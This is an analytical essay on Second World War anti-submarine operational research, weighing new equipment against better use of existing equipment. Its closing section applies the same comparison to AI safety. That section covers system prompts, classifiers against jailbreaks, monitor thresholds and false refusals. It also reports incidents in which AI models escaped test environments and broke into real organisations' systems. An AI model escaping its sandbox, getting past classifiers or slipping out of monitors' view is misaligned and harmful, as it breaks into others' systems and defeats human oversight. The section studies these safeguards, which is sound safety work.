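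The analysts also advised ships to search side by side. A U-boat that hears a single ship coming can slip away to the side, but when ships search side by side, this takes it into the path of the next one. The *United States Fleet Anti-Submarine Instructions* include "retiring search plans" for use against a submerged submarine, so this kind of search became standard doctrine.

For aircraft, patrolling a box around the U-boat took far fewer flying hours than keeping it submerged until it was exhausted. To keep the boat down, aircraft had to search the whole circle about three times an hour. To catch it coming out, they only had to watch the edge. The area grows with the square of the time, but the edge grows only in proportion to it. Using the assumptions in *Offensive Search*, the number of aircraft that must be in the air at once is:

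| Hours since contact | Keeping the U-boat down | Patrolling the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 3 |
| 24 | 39 | 5 |
| 36 | 88 | 8 |

The four hunts in 1943 meant to exhaust a U-boat averaged less than a third of the flying hours that the calculation required, so they did not test the method fairly. But few commanders could have spared 88 aircraft for one U-boat.

The group wrote the first of its numbered research reports on this problem in May 1943, after the hunts had begun. It isn't clear whether the analysts or the aircrews thought of the box first.

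### Aircraft from escort carriers

Escort carriers, small aircraft carriers mostly built on merchant hulls, could take aircraft into parts of the Atlantic that land-based aircraft seldom reached. Each sailed with three or four destroyers, and usually stayed with a convoy in dangerous waters and left it to hunt U-boats elsewhere. ASWORG studied their operations to learn how well their aircraft searched and attacked. One member of the group went on a cruise to observe.

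Fighters and bombers hunted in pairs. The fighter attacked first with its guns to keep the U-boat's gunners occupied, and the bomber followed with depth charges. More aircraft waited on deck to join the attack.

Between March 1943 and mid-February 1944 the carriers' aircraft attacked 60 U-boats. By ASWORG's count they sank 26 from May to December 1943 alone, or at least 43 per cent of the boats they attacked over the whole period. In those eight months the carriers protected 2,237 merchant ships crossing the Atlantic in convoys to and from the Mediterranean, and U-boats sank one of the ships.

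The carriers were probably only partly responsible for that. Losses fell across the Atlantic after May 1943, and the study did not compare these convoys with similar ones without carriers. The carriers also went where the Navy's daily estimates put the U-boats, and those estimates almost certainly drew on decoded German messages.

ASWORG also reports that 51 flights from one carrier in a day covered 18,500 square miles to within a mile and 90,000 to within five miles. The second area is almost five times the first, which is possible only if the tracks hardly ever came within ten miles of each other. But the tracks crowded together near the ship, so the 90,000 figure is probably the length of the tracks multiplied by ten miles, and the area actually covered was smaller.

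The carrier study found that aircraft flying higher were no more likely to sight a U-boat, though height markedly affected their chances of surprising one. In the Bay of Biscay, however, aircraft above 2,000 feet had made far more sightings per sortie in good visibility. The carrier study had only 58 sightings, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in sightings from flying higher.

The analysts advised flying parallel tracks in a report dated 1 April 1944, nearly a year after the first carrier attack it describes. By then the surviving U-boats in the mid-Atlantic had become very wary and spent less time on the surface in daylight, so even a good search plan would have produced fewer sightings than in the summer of 1943.

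### The German acoustic torpedo

The group began studying the acoustic torpedo, which homed on propeller noise, before U-boats used it in large numbers. Early in 1943, intelligence indicated that the Germans were producing it. The Allies had only scraps of information about the torpedo, but the analysts had to work out how it would behave and how to divert it.

Both navies already had a suitable noisemaker for setting off acoustic mines, two parallel steel bars that banged together as a ship towed them through the water. It was harder to determine how many noisemakers a ship needed.

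According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, the British version of the noisemaker was 20 decibels louder than a ship, so it sounded as loud as the ship from ten times as far away. If a ship tows one 200 yards behind it, a torpedo that is equally sensitive in all directions will steer toward the noisemaker unless it comes within about 20 yards of the ship. One noisemaker is nearly always enough. The main danger is a torpedo fired from straight ahead, which could hit the ship on its way to the noisemaker.

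A torpedo that picks up sound poorly from behind is much harder to mislead, because it is likely to overtake the noisemaker and run on towards the ship. If sounds from behind reach its controls 30 decibels weaker than sounds from ahead, the noisemaker and the ship register about equally loudly when the torpedo is 50 yards past the noisemaker. At 100 yards past it, the ship registers 10 decibels louder, and the torpedo follows the ship.

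The British expected the torpedo to listen forwards, so they designed a system called Foxer with two noisemakers about 100 yards apart. If the torpedo passed one, it would detect the other to its side and turn back. The Americans assumed that it listened in all directions, and by July 1943 they were producing the FXR, which used a single noisemaker. A prisoner's false account of hydrophones along the torpedo's sides seemed to support the American assumption. Carlson's description of the torpedo, with two listening beams angled forward, fits the British assumption better.

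In September 1943, U-boats attacking Convoys ONS 18 and ON 202 sank three escorts and damaged another, hitting at least three of the four with acoustic torpedoes. The Germans claimed to have sunk 12 escorts. The navies had worked for months on countering acoustic torpedoes, but their partial answer, Foxer, was hard to deploy and hindered manoeuvring. It also came too late for this battle, as the Admiralty was still preparing to issue it on 23 September.

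Afterwards the analysts worked out the torpedo's possible paths under different assumptions about its speed, turning circle and ability to detect sound, and drew them on transparent templates to lay over a plot of the ship and its noisemakers. They also persuaded a laboratory to build what they thought were the torpedo's controls, and tests of these led to an important change in the Navy's instructions. By the end of 1943 escorts were equipped to tow one or two noisemakers.

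The group later said that the torpedo hit only one or two destroyers a month, far fewer than the Germans had hoped. Carlson's total of nearly two dozen escorts hit by the end of the war comes to just over one a month, so that figure seems right. It is harder to show that the noisemakers kept the number low. The Allies usually detected only the torpedoes that hit, and often could not tell whether those were acoustic. If U-boats fired few acoustic torpedoes at escorts, there would have been few hits even without noisemakers.

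The noisemakers also interfered with the ship's sonar, warned U-boats of its approach, and made the ship harder to manoeuvre. Slowing from 15 knots to 7 cut the distance at which the torpedo could home on a ship to about a fifth, but left the ship more exposed to ordinary torpedoes. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* concludes that high speed was the only change of tactics likely to be very effective, and few escorts could use it. This casts further doubt on Roberts's claim that no escort was hit after performing Step Aside correctly.

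### Into the Pacific and beyond

By late 1943 the U-boats were a smaller threat, and in November two analysts went to Pearl Harbor to help the American submarine force. In the summer and autumn of 1944 Japanese aircraft were finding American submarines so often that many captains feared, as German crews had, that the aircraft were homing on their radar, and they switched it off.

The analysts compared days when submarines used their radar with days when they did not. After allowing for radar's longer detection range compared with lookouts, they found the same number of aircraft contacts per day. Captains who kept their radar off were therefore losing warning of air attack without meeting fewer aircraft. The analysts reported on this in October 1944 and returned to the question in March 1945, so their first answer had evidently not settled it.

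Other members studied anti-aircraft fire, naval bombardment before landings, and defence against Japanese suicide aircraft. In October 1944 King renamed the organisation the Operations Research Group and moved it out of the Tenth Fleet. The anti-submarine analysts stayed behind as one section of the larger group. In August 1945 he asked the Secretary of the Navy to keep about a quarter of the group in peacetime. The Navy arranged to continue it under a contract with MIT, and in September it became the Operations Evaluation Group.

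## New equipment compared with better use of existing equipment

In 1941 Blackett wrote a short note on what scientists could do at a military headquarters. According to the Air Ministry, it inspired the US Navy to set up its own group. Blackett thought that British scientists had put too much effort into producing new devices and too little into using existing ones properly. He mocked people who responded to bad training and missing spare parts by demanding a new gadget, as though it would arrive with spares and trained crews. Two decades later, in *Studies of War*, Blackett (1962) was still arguing against the belief that some new weapon had transformed war.

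He wrote in 1941 that new weapons go into service "relatively untested", so their first months in use are an extension of their trials. In his example, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but in action A scores two successes and B four. If the department is right and crews use both weapons equally often, each of the six successes has a 60 per cent chance of being A's. A will still get two or fewer of them about 18 per cent of the time, so a commander relying on these results could easily discard the better weapon.

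In its strongest form, Blackett's argument implies that a commander would gain more, and sooner, by using his existing equipment properly than by waiting for new equipment.

### Patrols and convoys off the American coast

The losses off the American coast in 1942 support him. By 1 April, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, about 80 small ships and 160 aircraft were patrolling set routes between Maine and Florida, while merchant ships sailed them alone. U-boats sank 115 ships in the western Atlantic in May and 122 in June. By May, Canadian tanker convoys were passing through the same waters to the Caribbean without loss. Losses fell as the US Navy, with little input from scientists, extended its own coastal convoys and their air cover.

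The Navy had feared that weakly escorted convoys would only gather targets for the U-boats, and Russell agrees that it was desperately short of escorts. According to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*, Britain provided 24 trawlers and 10 corvettes in February, which made small daytime convoys possible. Some of the improvement therefore came from extra ships. The U-boats also moved on to the Caribbean and South America, and losses there offset part of the gain. Even so, the Canadian convoys suggest that the Allies could have saved many ships that spring with the forces they had.

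### What the new equipment did

Changing tactics could not help an aircraft reach a convoy beyond its range. In the mid-Atlantic gap, U-boats could gather on the surface by day with little risk of air attack. The Allies closed the gap mainly with very-long-range Liberator bombers, which carried extra fuel.

Judging by the convoy records, each flight saved on average a little over a quarter of a merchant ship. On days with air cover, an average of four aircraft together prevented roughly one sinking, after allowing for the smaller U-boat packs on those days. An aircraft that made five flights a month would therefore save more than one ship a month, provided it always reached a convoy that U-boats had already found.

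One Coastal Command squadron was already flying the Liberator in the autumn of 1941, but two more very-long-range squadrons joined it only in the spring of 1943. Much of the delay came from disputes over who should have the aircraft, so closing the mid-Atlantic air gap was partly a matter of making better use of an existing bomber. Coastal Command had been short of aircraft from the start. Bowhill, its chief until June 1941, says in *Despatch by ACM Sir Frederick W Bowhill on the Air Operations* that too few aircraft and aerodromes made its early work very difficult.

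Escort carriers could also fill the gap. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the British found how to beat a wolf pack in late 1941, west of Gibraltar, by combining centimetre radar, large and well-trained escort groups, carrier aircraft and very-long-range aircraft. Almost a year and a half passed before the Allies had enough of all these for the main convoy routes. American carrier aircraft later sank at least 43 per cent of the U-boats they attacked, several times Coastal Command's rate in 1942, but shallower bomb settings and new weapons also helped.

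Ship-borne direction finding used the radio signals that U-boats sent while shadowing a convoy. In 1939 shore stations could place a transmitter only to within about 50 miles, and nobody had a direction-finding set small enough for a ship. Once escorts carried one, their commander could learn the bearing of a nearby U-boat as soon as it transmitted. An escort running down that bearing at 20 knots would cover 15 miles in 45 minutes and force the boat to dive. Submerged at 4 knots, the boat fell three miles behind a 7-knot convoy every hour, and the convoy could change course before the boat surfaced.

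In the summer of 1942 only one Canadian escort had the new direction-finding set, although the Canadians were escorting the slow convoys. Direction finding is hard to assess by sinking rate, because the escort still had to find the U-boat by sonar and sink it with a weapon. Much of its value lay in preventing attacks.

Hedgehog threw 24 small contact-fuzed bombs ahead of the ship, so the ship could fire while it still had sonar contact with the U-boat. The Naval Submarine League puts the average range of British sonar at about 1,300 yards, with the last 200 yards blind. A ship attacking with depth charges at 15 knots took 24 seconds to cross that blind zone, and the charges then took about 20 seconds to sink to 200 feet. In those 44 seconds or so, a U-boat at 4 knots could travel 100 yards, and a charge had to explode within a few yards to sink it.

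The figures usually quoted for the Royal Navy are 47 sinkings in 268 Hedgehog attacks (18 per cent) and about 85 in 5,174 depth-charge attacks (less than 2 per cent). The true gap was probably smaller, because ships also used depth charges on doubtful contacts and to keep U-boats submerged. McCartney's work on the Channel wrecks also reattributed several sinkings from Hedgehog to depth charges.

The air-dropped homing torpedo steered towards a submerged U-boat's propeller noise. American engineers began work on it in December 1941, and aircrews first used it in May 1943. The usual American count is 37 submarines sunk in 204 attacks, again 18 per cent. It was most clearly useful against boats that had been submerged for more than 15 seconds. Depth bombs almost never harmed these boats, so the torpedo added sinkings that no adjustment of the depth charge could have produced.

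### Gains, delays and costs

These are the main changes in the use of existing equipment. Delays run roughly from the first proposal or request to general use.

| Change | What it improved | Gain | Delay | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned flying | Flying hours | 61% in one squadron | About a year, then gradual spread | Planning and record-keeping | One squadron's three good months |
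| White paint | Sightings and attacks | About 30%, predicted | Under a year | Paint | Trials in poor conditions |
| Patrols above 2,000 feet | Sightings per sortie | 27–86% | Little | Almost none | Flight records, heights not random |
| 25-foot setting | Sinkings per attack | From near zero to about 24% for boats near the surface, in theory | Two and a half years | New pistol | Strong calculation, mixed records |
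| New aiming point | Sinkings per attack | About 50% | Months | Cameras | Photographs, estimated effect |
| Wider spacing of charges | Sinkings per attack | About 35% | Months | Almost none | Calculation from photographs |
| Larger convoys | Share of ships lost | Roughly halved | About six months | Slower delivery of cargo | Two years of records, similar American results |

The table for new equipment covers the same points:

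| Change | What it improved | Gain | Delay | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centimetre radar | Sightings per hour | 3½ times in theory, about double at first | About three years from the laboratory | New sets, which bombers also needed | Two successive months in the Bay of Biscay |
| Torpex | Sinkings per attack | About a quarter | Seven months | Scarce explosive | Calculation |
| Mark III bombsight | Sinkings per attack | About 35% | Two years | New sight | 32 attacks |
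| Very-long-range aircraft | Ships lost in threatened convoys | About 60% fewer on covered days | Eighteen months | Bombers lost to other work | Same convoys, different days |
| Escort carriers | Flying within reach of U-boats | 43% or more of boats attacked | Almost a year and a half | A carrier and three or four destroyers | No comparison group |
| Ship-borne direction finding | Contact with convoys | Unknown | Still scarce in mid-1942 | New receivers | Nothing that isolates it |
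| Hedgehog | Sinkings per ship attack | Up to tenfold | Years | New launcher and bombs | Many attacks, some wrongly credited |
| Homing torpedo | Sinkings of submerged boats | From about 1% to 18% | Seventeen months | New weapon | 204 attacks |

New equipment brought improvements at least as large as those from better use of existing equipment. Most changes in use improved one part of the operation by between a third and two thirds. Radar, Hedgehog and the homing torpedo each doubled performance in the part they affected, or improved it by much more. The new depth-charge setting achieved far more than most changes in use because the old setting was almost useless against surfaced U-boats.

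Better use of existing equipment wasn't always quicker to introduce either. The 25-foot depth-charge setting took longer to reach crews than the homing torpedo. According to the Naval Submarine League, the American group usually took one or two months to turn an idea into action, but one of the League's examples is larger convoys, and Blackett's group took far longer to win approval for those. HistoryNet says planned maintenance doubled each aircraft's monthly flying hours and all Coastal Command units swiftly adopted it. The Air Ministry's account reports a smaller gain and slower adoption.

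Blackett's case is strongest on cost. Repainting aircraft, adopting a new aiming rule and enlarging convoys required no new factories. At the end of March 1945, the RAF had about 200 scientific officers doing operational research across all its commands at home and overseas.

Both tables list mostly successes, which makes new equipment in particular look better than it was, because a failed device wastes design work and production. The obvious omission is the 600-pound bomb, which the Air Ministry historians say Coastal Command decided to proceed with at a meeting the ORS did not attend. They judge the 250-pound depth charge the best weapon of its kind throughout the war. They also quote the physicist J. D. Bernal, who thought the Germans, with no equivalent research sections, had spent heavily on weapons that such research would have shown to be useless.

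### Looking for a factor of three

In the textbook they wrote from the American group's experience, Morse and Kimball advised analysts to compare an operation's results with its theoretical best and look for differences of about a factor of three. They called this factor a "hemibel", or half a bel, because a bel is a factor of ten and the square root of ten is about 3.2. If an operation was already within a hemibel of its theoretical best, further adjustment was unlikely to produce a large gain.

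Wartime numbers were seldom large enough for a finer test. If theory predicts nine sinkings and only three occur, something is probably wrong, because chance alone would produce three or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time. If six occur, chance alone would produce six or fewer about 21 per cent of the time.

The rule fits several of the comparisons that analysts made:

| Comparison | Expected result divided by actual | Likely reason |
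|---|---|---|
| Sightings off Morocco | 7 | U-boats stayed submerged |
| Sightings in the Bay, winter 1942–43 | 5 | Search receivers |
| Sightings in spring 1941 | 4 | U-boats dived first |
| American depth bombs | 1.8 | Bombs fired too deep |
| Sightings in the Bay, summer 1942 | 1.3 | Ordinary error |
| British depth charges | 1.1 | Little left to correct |

The American bombs show the risk of applying the hemibel rule too strictly. The rule is more useful for deciding what to investigate first than for deciding when to stop. The bombs' results were well within a factor of three of the prediction, yet there was a fault that engineers could fix. Analysts could identify it because they could test the bombs directly and had British results for comparison.

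### Why a change of use could gain so much

No one had properly tested several wartime practices, such as the 100-foot depth setting and the Admiralty's rule for escorts, so they could have been very far from the best.

Gains in different links of the chain also multiply. If planned flying adds 60 per cent to the hours, white paint adds 30 per cent to sightings, the new aiming point adds 50 per cent to sinkings per attack, and wider spacing another 35 per cent, the combined gain is:

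**1.6 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.35 = 4.2**

The real total would have been lower, since some of these gains overlapped. Gains from new equipment multiply in the same way, so multiplication doesn't favour either kind of change.

Adjusting existing equipment could also save the time needed to design something new. In 1939, according to Baxter, a completely new anti-submarine weapon might have taken two years to perfect, so Coastal Command turned to the Navy's depth charge.

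Changes in how equipment was used were often harder for the enemy to detect than new equipment. Radar gave off a signal that a receiver could pick up, and the enemy could recover a set from a crashed aircraft. A depth charge with a new setting looked the same as before, and the captured crews who noticed a difference attributed it to the explosive. The enemy did respond to some changes, though, as when U-boats surfaced at night because aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay by day.

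Secrecy was also less of an advantage than it seems, because both sides reacted slowly to new devices. McCue argues that a device that could be defeated in principle might still be useful while the enemy worked out what it was, argued about it, and built a countermeasure. He quotes Admiral King's view that operations research sped up the American reaction in several critical cases. In these cases the scientists helped the Navy respond to new equipment, including the enemy's.

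### The limits of better use

Correcting a bad setting brings a gain only once. After the British corrected the depth setting, their attacks achieved 87 per cent of what theory predicted, so matching the theory exactly would have added only about 15 per cent more sinkings. To do much better, they needed more accurate aim, larger loads or a different weapon. The Naval Submarine League similarly notes that the first use of operational research in general often brings outstanding results, while later improvements are sometimes less spectacular.

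Better use of existing equipment could not provide a capability that the equipment lacked. Planned flying gave a short-range squadron more flying hours, but its aircraft still could not reach the mid-Atlantic. Even good lookouts could not see a submerged U-boat.

Many gains needed both new equipment and better methods. The 25-foot setting needed a new pistol, and the new aiming rule came from cameras that photographed the attacks. New radar was much less useful until crews knew how high to fly and how long to watch the screen. Scientists also pressed for equipment. The Naval Submarine League's list of British achievements in operational research includes getting more Liberators, speeding up the use of the Leigh Light at night, and putting direction finding into service.

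Blackett's earlier work on anti-aircraft guns shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of new equipment from that of better use. At the start of the German night bombing, the guns fired about 20,000 rounds for each aircraft they shot down, and by the following summer they fired about 4,000. He attributed the gain to improvements in both methods and instruments, but did not say how much each contributed.

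### Codebreaking

Codebreaking doesn't fit either table, because its main use was to tell commanders where to send ships and aircraft, or where not to.

According to Russell, the British captured an Enigma cipher machine from U-110 in May 1941, after escorts forced the boat to the surface. From June to December, codebreakers read German naval signals within about 48 hours. In February 1942 the Germans introduced a more complex code, Triton, which the Allies could not read for ten months. They broke it in December, but for most of that month they decoded messages too late to use them. By February 1943 the average delay was a little over a day.

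A one-day delay in decryption ruled out most direct attacks, because a surfaced U-boat travelling at 10 knots could be 240 miles away by then. The delay mattered less for steering convoys. If Dönitz ordered a patrol line to be ready in three days, the Admiralty could still send a convoy round it. But many messages contained only weather or fuel reports, and others gave no position. German codebreakers were also reading Allied convoy signals, which helped Dönitz move his packs.

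Shipping losses did not closely follow whether the Allies could read German codes. Losses were heavy during the 1942 blackout, but many of the ships sunk then were sailing alone off the American coast. They were heavy again in March 1943, after the codebreakers had regained access, although a German change of code books shut them out for about nine days that month. Russell thinks that knowing U-boat positions helped keep North Atlantic convoys fairly safe between December and early February. Winter weather may have helped too. He finds it extremely difficult to establish how much codebreaking contributed to the eventual victory, because radar, aircraft, sonar, escorts and training were all improving at the same time.

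### The victory of May 1943

The Naval Submarine League counts 193 U-boats sunk in the 44 months to April 1943 and 100 in the next three months, a rise from about four a month to 33. Many more U-boats were at sea by 1943, which explains part of the increase over the whole war but very little of the jump between March and May.

The timing favours numbers and new equipment as the explanation for the sudden change in spring 1943. White paint dated from 1941 and the 25-foot setting from July 1942, so neither can account for it. Larger convoys and wider spacing of charges were introduced closer to that spring, but so were support groups, escort carriers, extra Liberators, centimetre radar over the Bay of Biscay, and the first homing torpedoes.

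The effect of training is harder to date. Escort commanders had been taking the Liverpool course since early 1942, and aircrews who practised more dropped their depth charges more accurately. New U-boat commanders, meanwhile, were less skilled than those they replaced. Allied training built up gradually, so it probably does more to explain why the reinforcements were effective than why the change was so abrupt.

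Shipbuilding helped the Allies replace lost merchant ships, but it does not explain the U-boat losses of May 1943. In 1942 the Allies lost merchant ships faster than they could replace them, as Russell notes, but American yards were increasing production rapidly. As production rose, Dönitz needed to sink more ships each month to have the same effect. Germany could therefore have lost the contest over tonnage even if it had sunk more merchant ships for each U-boat lost in the convoy battles.

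The timing of an improvement shows only which change came last. If Coastal Command's depth charges had still been exploding at 100 feet in 1943, its extra aircraft would have sunk almost none of the surfaced U-boats they attacked that year. The correct depth setting would also have made no difference around the convoys if aircraft had been unable to reach them.

Because the gains from better use and new equipment multiply, it is misleading to ask what percentage of the victory each deserves. Suppose each multiplied sinkings by four, so that one sinking became 16. Without the better use there would have been four sinkings, which is 12 fewer, or 75 per cent. The same is true of the equipment, so advocates of each could honestly claim three quarters of the result.

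Sternhell and Thorndike say in their preface that they leave out personnel training, describe intelligence work in little detail, and largely neglect the indirect effects of strategic bombing. Their figures are therefore much better suited to comparing tactics or weapons in particular attacks than to dividing credit for the defeat of the U-boats in May 1943.

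## Deployment configuration compared with retraining in AI safety

Blackett's question about weapons has a counterpart in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm. If an AI model behaves badly, the company that built it can run it differently or change the model itself.

A large language model, such as GPT from the American company OpenAI or Claude from its rival Anthropic, stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. Retraining means training the model further in order to change its behaviour. Deployment configuration is everything else about the running system that someone can change while the weights stay the same:

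| Setting | What someone can change |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The text a model receives before the user's request, called the system prompt |
| Harness | The program that feeds information to the model, stores its earlier work and carries out its actions |
| Tools and network | The programs, files and websites the model can reach |
| Classifiers | Smaller models that label requests and replies, and block some of them |
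| Monitors | Systems that follow a longer stretch of work and can alert a person or stop it |
| Access rules | Who may use the model, and with which safeguards |

Deployment configuration and retraining overlap somewhat. A classifier is a trained model, so improving one usually means retraining it, though the main model stays the same. Training can also create a deployment setting. According to the safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, the company trained Astra to let OpenAI make the model refuse more requests from users the company had flagged as high-risk.

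The two approaches differ in several ways:

| | Configuration | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes for an instruction or access rule, longer for a new classifier | Hours or days of training, then new safety tests |
| Cost in use | Extra computing, reviewers' time, refusals of harmless requests | Little extra computing, but possible loss of other abilities |
| Reversal | Restore the old setting | Go back to the old weights |
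| Coverage | Only where the setting is in force | Every use of the new weights |
| Left unchanged | What the model can do and tends to do | Tools, network access, and failures the training did not target |

Coverage matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or instructions. A business that rents access to a model can change the instructions and tools but usually can't retrain it.

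### How much a harness can matter

The clearest recent measurement of how configuration affects a model concerns its ability rather than its safety. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long conversations.

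The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons. This table compares the harnesses at the same level:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
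| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapter was better and cheaper at every level, with the same weights.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly on the same games. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in its own products, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it produced a sixth as much text. The increase in score is close to the factor of three that Morse and Kimball told analysts to look for.

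The new model raised scores more than the new settings did. On the standard harness, Astra's best score was eight times Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness and made the gain look almost thirteenfold. The eightfold gain does not measure the effect of retraining, because Astra is a new model and not a corrected version of Sol.

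ARC Prize defends its standard harness as the fairest way to compare models from different companies, and now reports both scores. In safety testing, a company that looks for dangerous abilities with a poor harness will underestimate what someone with a better one could get from the same model.

### Instructions

Anthropic tested how instructions affect its newest model in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often several models gave harmful help when asked for it, in 16 subject areas and seven languages. It gives results for each model alone and on the company's claude.ai website, where a system prompt includes safety instructions. It also reports how often the models refused harmless requests on the same subjects.

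| Model | Harmful replies, model alone | Harmful replies, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Fable 5.1 did worst of the four models without the instructions and almost as well as the best with them. The instructions cut its harmful replies by a factor of 11 but also led it to refuse about one harmless request in 300. Most of the gap between it and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of those replies discouraged drug use.

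System prompt instructions helped less in some longer conversations. In Anthropic's simulated conversations about elections, the model behaved appropriately throughout 90 per cent of them without the system prompt and 88 per cent with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a refusal later in a conversation, and the system prompt only partly corrected this. Businesses that build their own products on the model do not get the claude.ai instructions and would have to write similar ones themselves.

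### Classifiers

Classifiers can block harmful replies that the model itself would give. Anthropic's early versions checked requests and replies separately. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also increased the computation needed by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse another 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

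The newer version screens every conversation with a probe that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the exchange, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. This version adds about 1 per cent to the compute used, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. On a million such requests, that would be 500 refusals instead of 3,800.

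People hired to attack the newer system found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. That figure is not comparable with the 4.4 per cent, because most of the attempts were presumably steps towards an attack that never worked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But an attack that got good answers to a few of them could still be dangerous.

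False refusals can also be much more common in specialist work than in general use. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models screened biological sequences, including some for toxins. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6 per cent of the harmless records and Opus 4.8 with 6.6 per cent. The refusals could have come from the models' training or from a classifier, so they aren't clear evidence against either approach.

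### One model with two levels of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public with classifiers that block risky work in biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes an earlier pair that Anthropic released in the same way in June.

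When a classifier flags a security request, Fable 5.1 usually passes it to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. In tests with its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in a version of Firefox into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. The classifiers flagged every security test Anthropic tried, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives the public practically no more help with such attacks than Opus 4.8.

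No plausible amount of retraining would have let Anthropic offer both products at once from the same weights. But the arrangement has a drawback for ordinary users. In one test of coding agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks), about half of Fable 5.1's runs fell back to Opus 4.8. The share is probably lower in normal use because the test contained planted attacks, but Anthropic says it is deliberately blocking some harmless work while it improves the classifiers.

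The safeguards also depend on what one model can contribute to a larger effort. Outside testers spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working attack from it alone. In four sessions they produced one by also using a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well on their own.

### Choosing a monitor's threshold

A monitor often sends its alerts to human reviewers, who can read only a limited number. In this hypothetical example, a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and in 20 of them the model does something seriously harmful. The monitor gives every session a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert when the score is above a chosen threshold. Reviewers read 200 alerts a day, picked at random, and can stop any harmful session they read about.

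| Threshold | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Total alerts | Harmful sessions that reviewers read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 5,000 | 5,019 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 16 | 1,000 | 1,016 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 12 | 200 | 212 | 11.3 |
| 95 | 9 | 50 | 59 | 9.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4.0 |

At a threshold of 50, the monitor flags 19 of the 20 harmful sessions, but the reviewers read fewer than one of those 19 on an average day. At 99, they read every alert and have almost nothing to do. The best threshold is just above 90, where the alerts exactly fill their day. Gordon's mechanics were in a similar position, except that here a longer queue does harm. Reviewers can avoid that harm by starting with the highest scores, because they then read the same 200 alerts however low the threshold is.

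The company could do better by adding a second check, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Suppose it sets the threshold at 50 and passes the 5,019 flagged sessions to a stronger monitor, which flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. That leaves about 117 alerts, and the reviewers see 17 harmful sessions a day instead of 11.

Now suppose that retraining halves the number of harmful sessions to ten a day:

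| | Harmful sessions that reviewers miss each day |
|---|---|
| One monitor, threshold 90 | 8.7 |
| One monitor and retraining | 4.2 |
| Two monitors | 2.9 |
| Two monitors and retraining | 1.5 |

The gains from retraining and monitoring multiply, as gains did in the chain from flying hours to sunk U-boats, if retraining removes obvious and well-hidden harm in equal proportion. If it mostly removes the obvious kind, the monitors will catch a smaller share of what is left.

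### When the settings were wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

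Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs. The search found six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a computer to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment.

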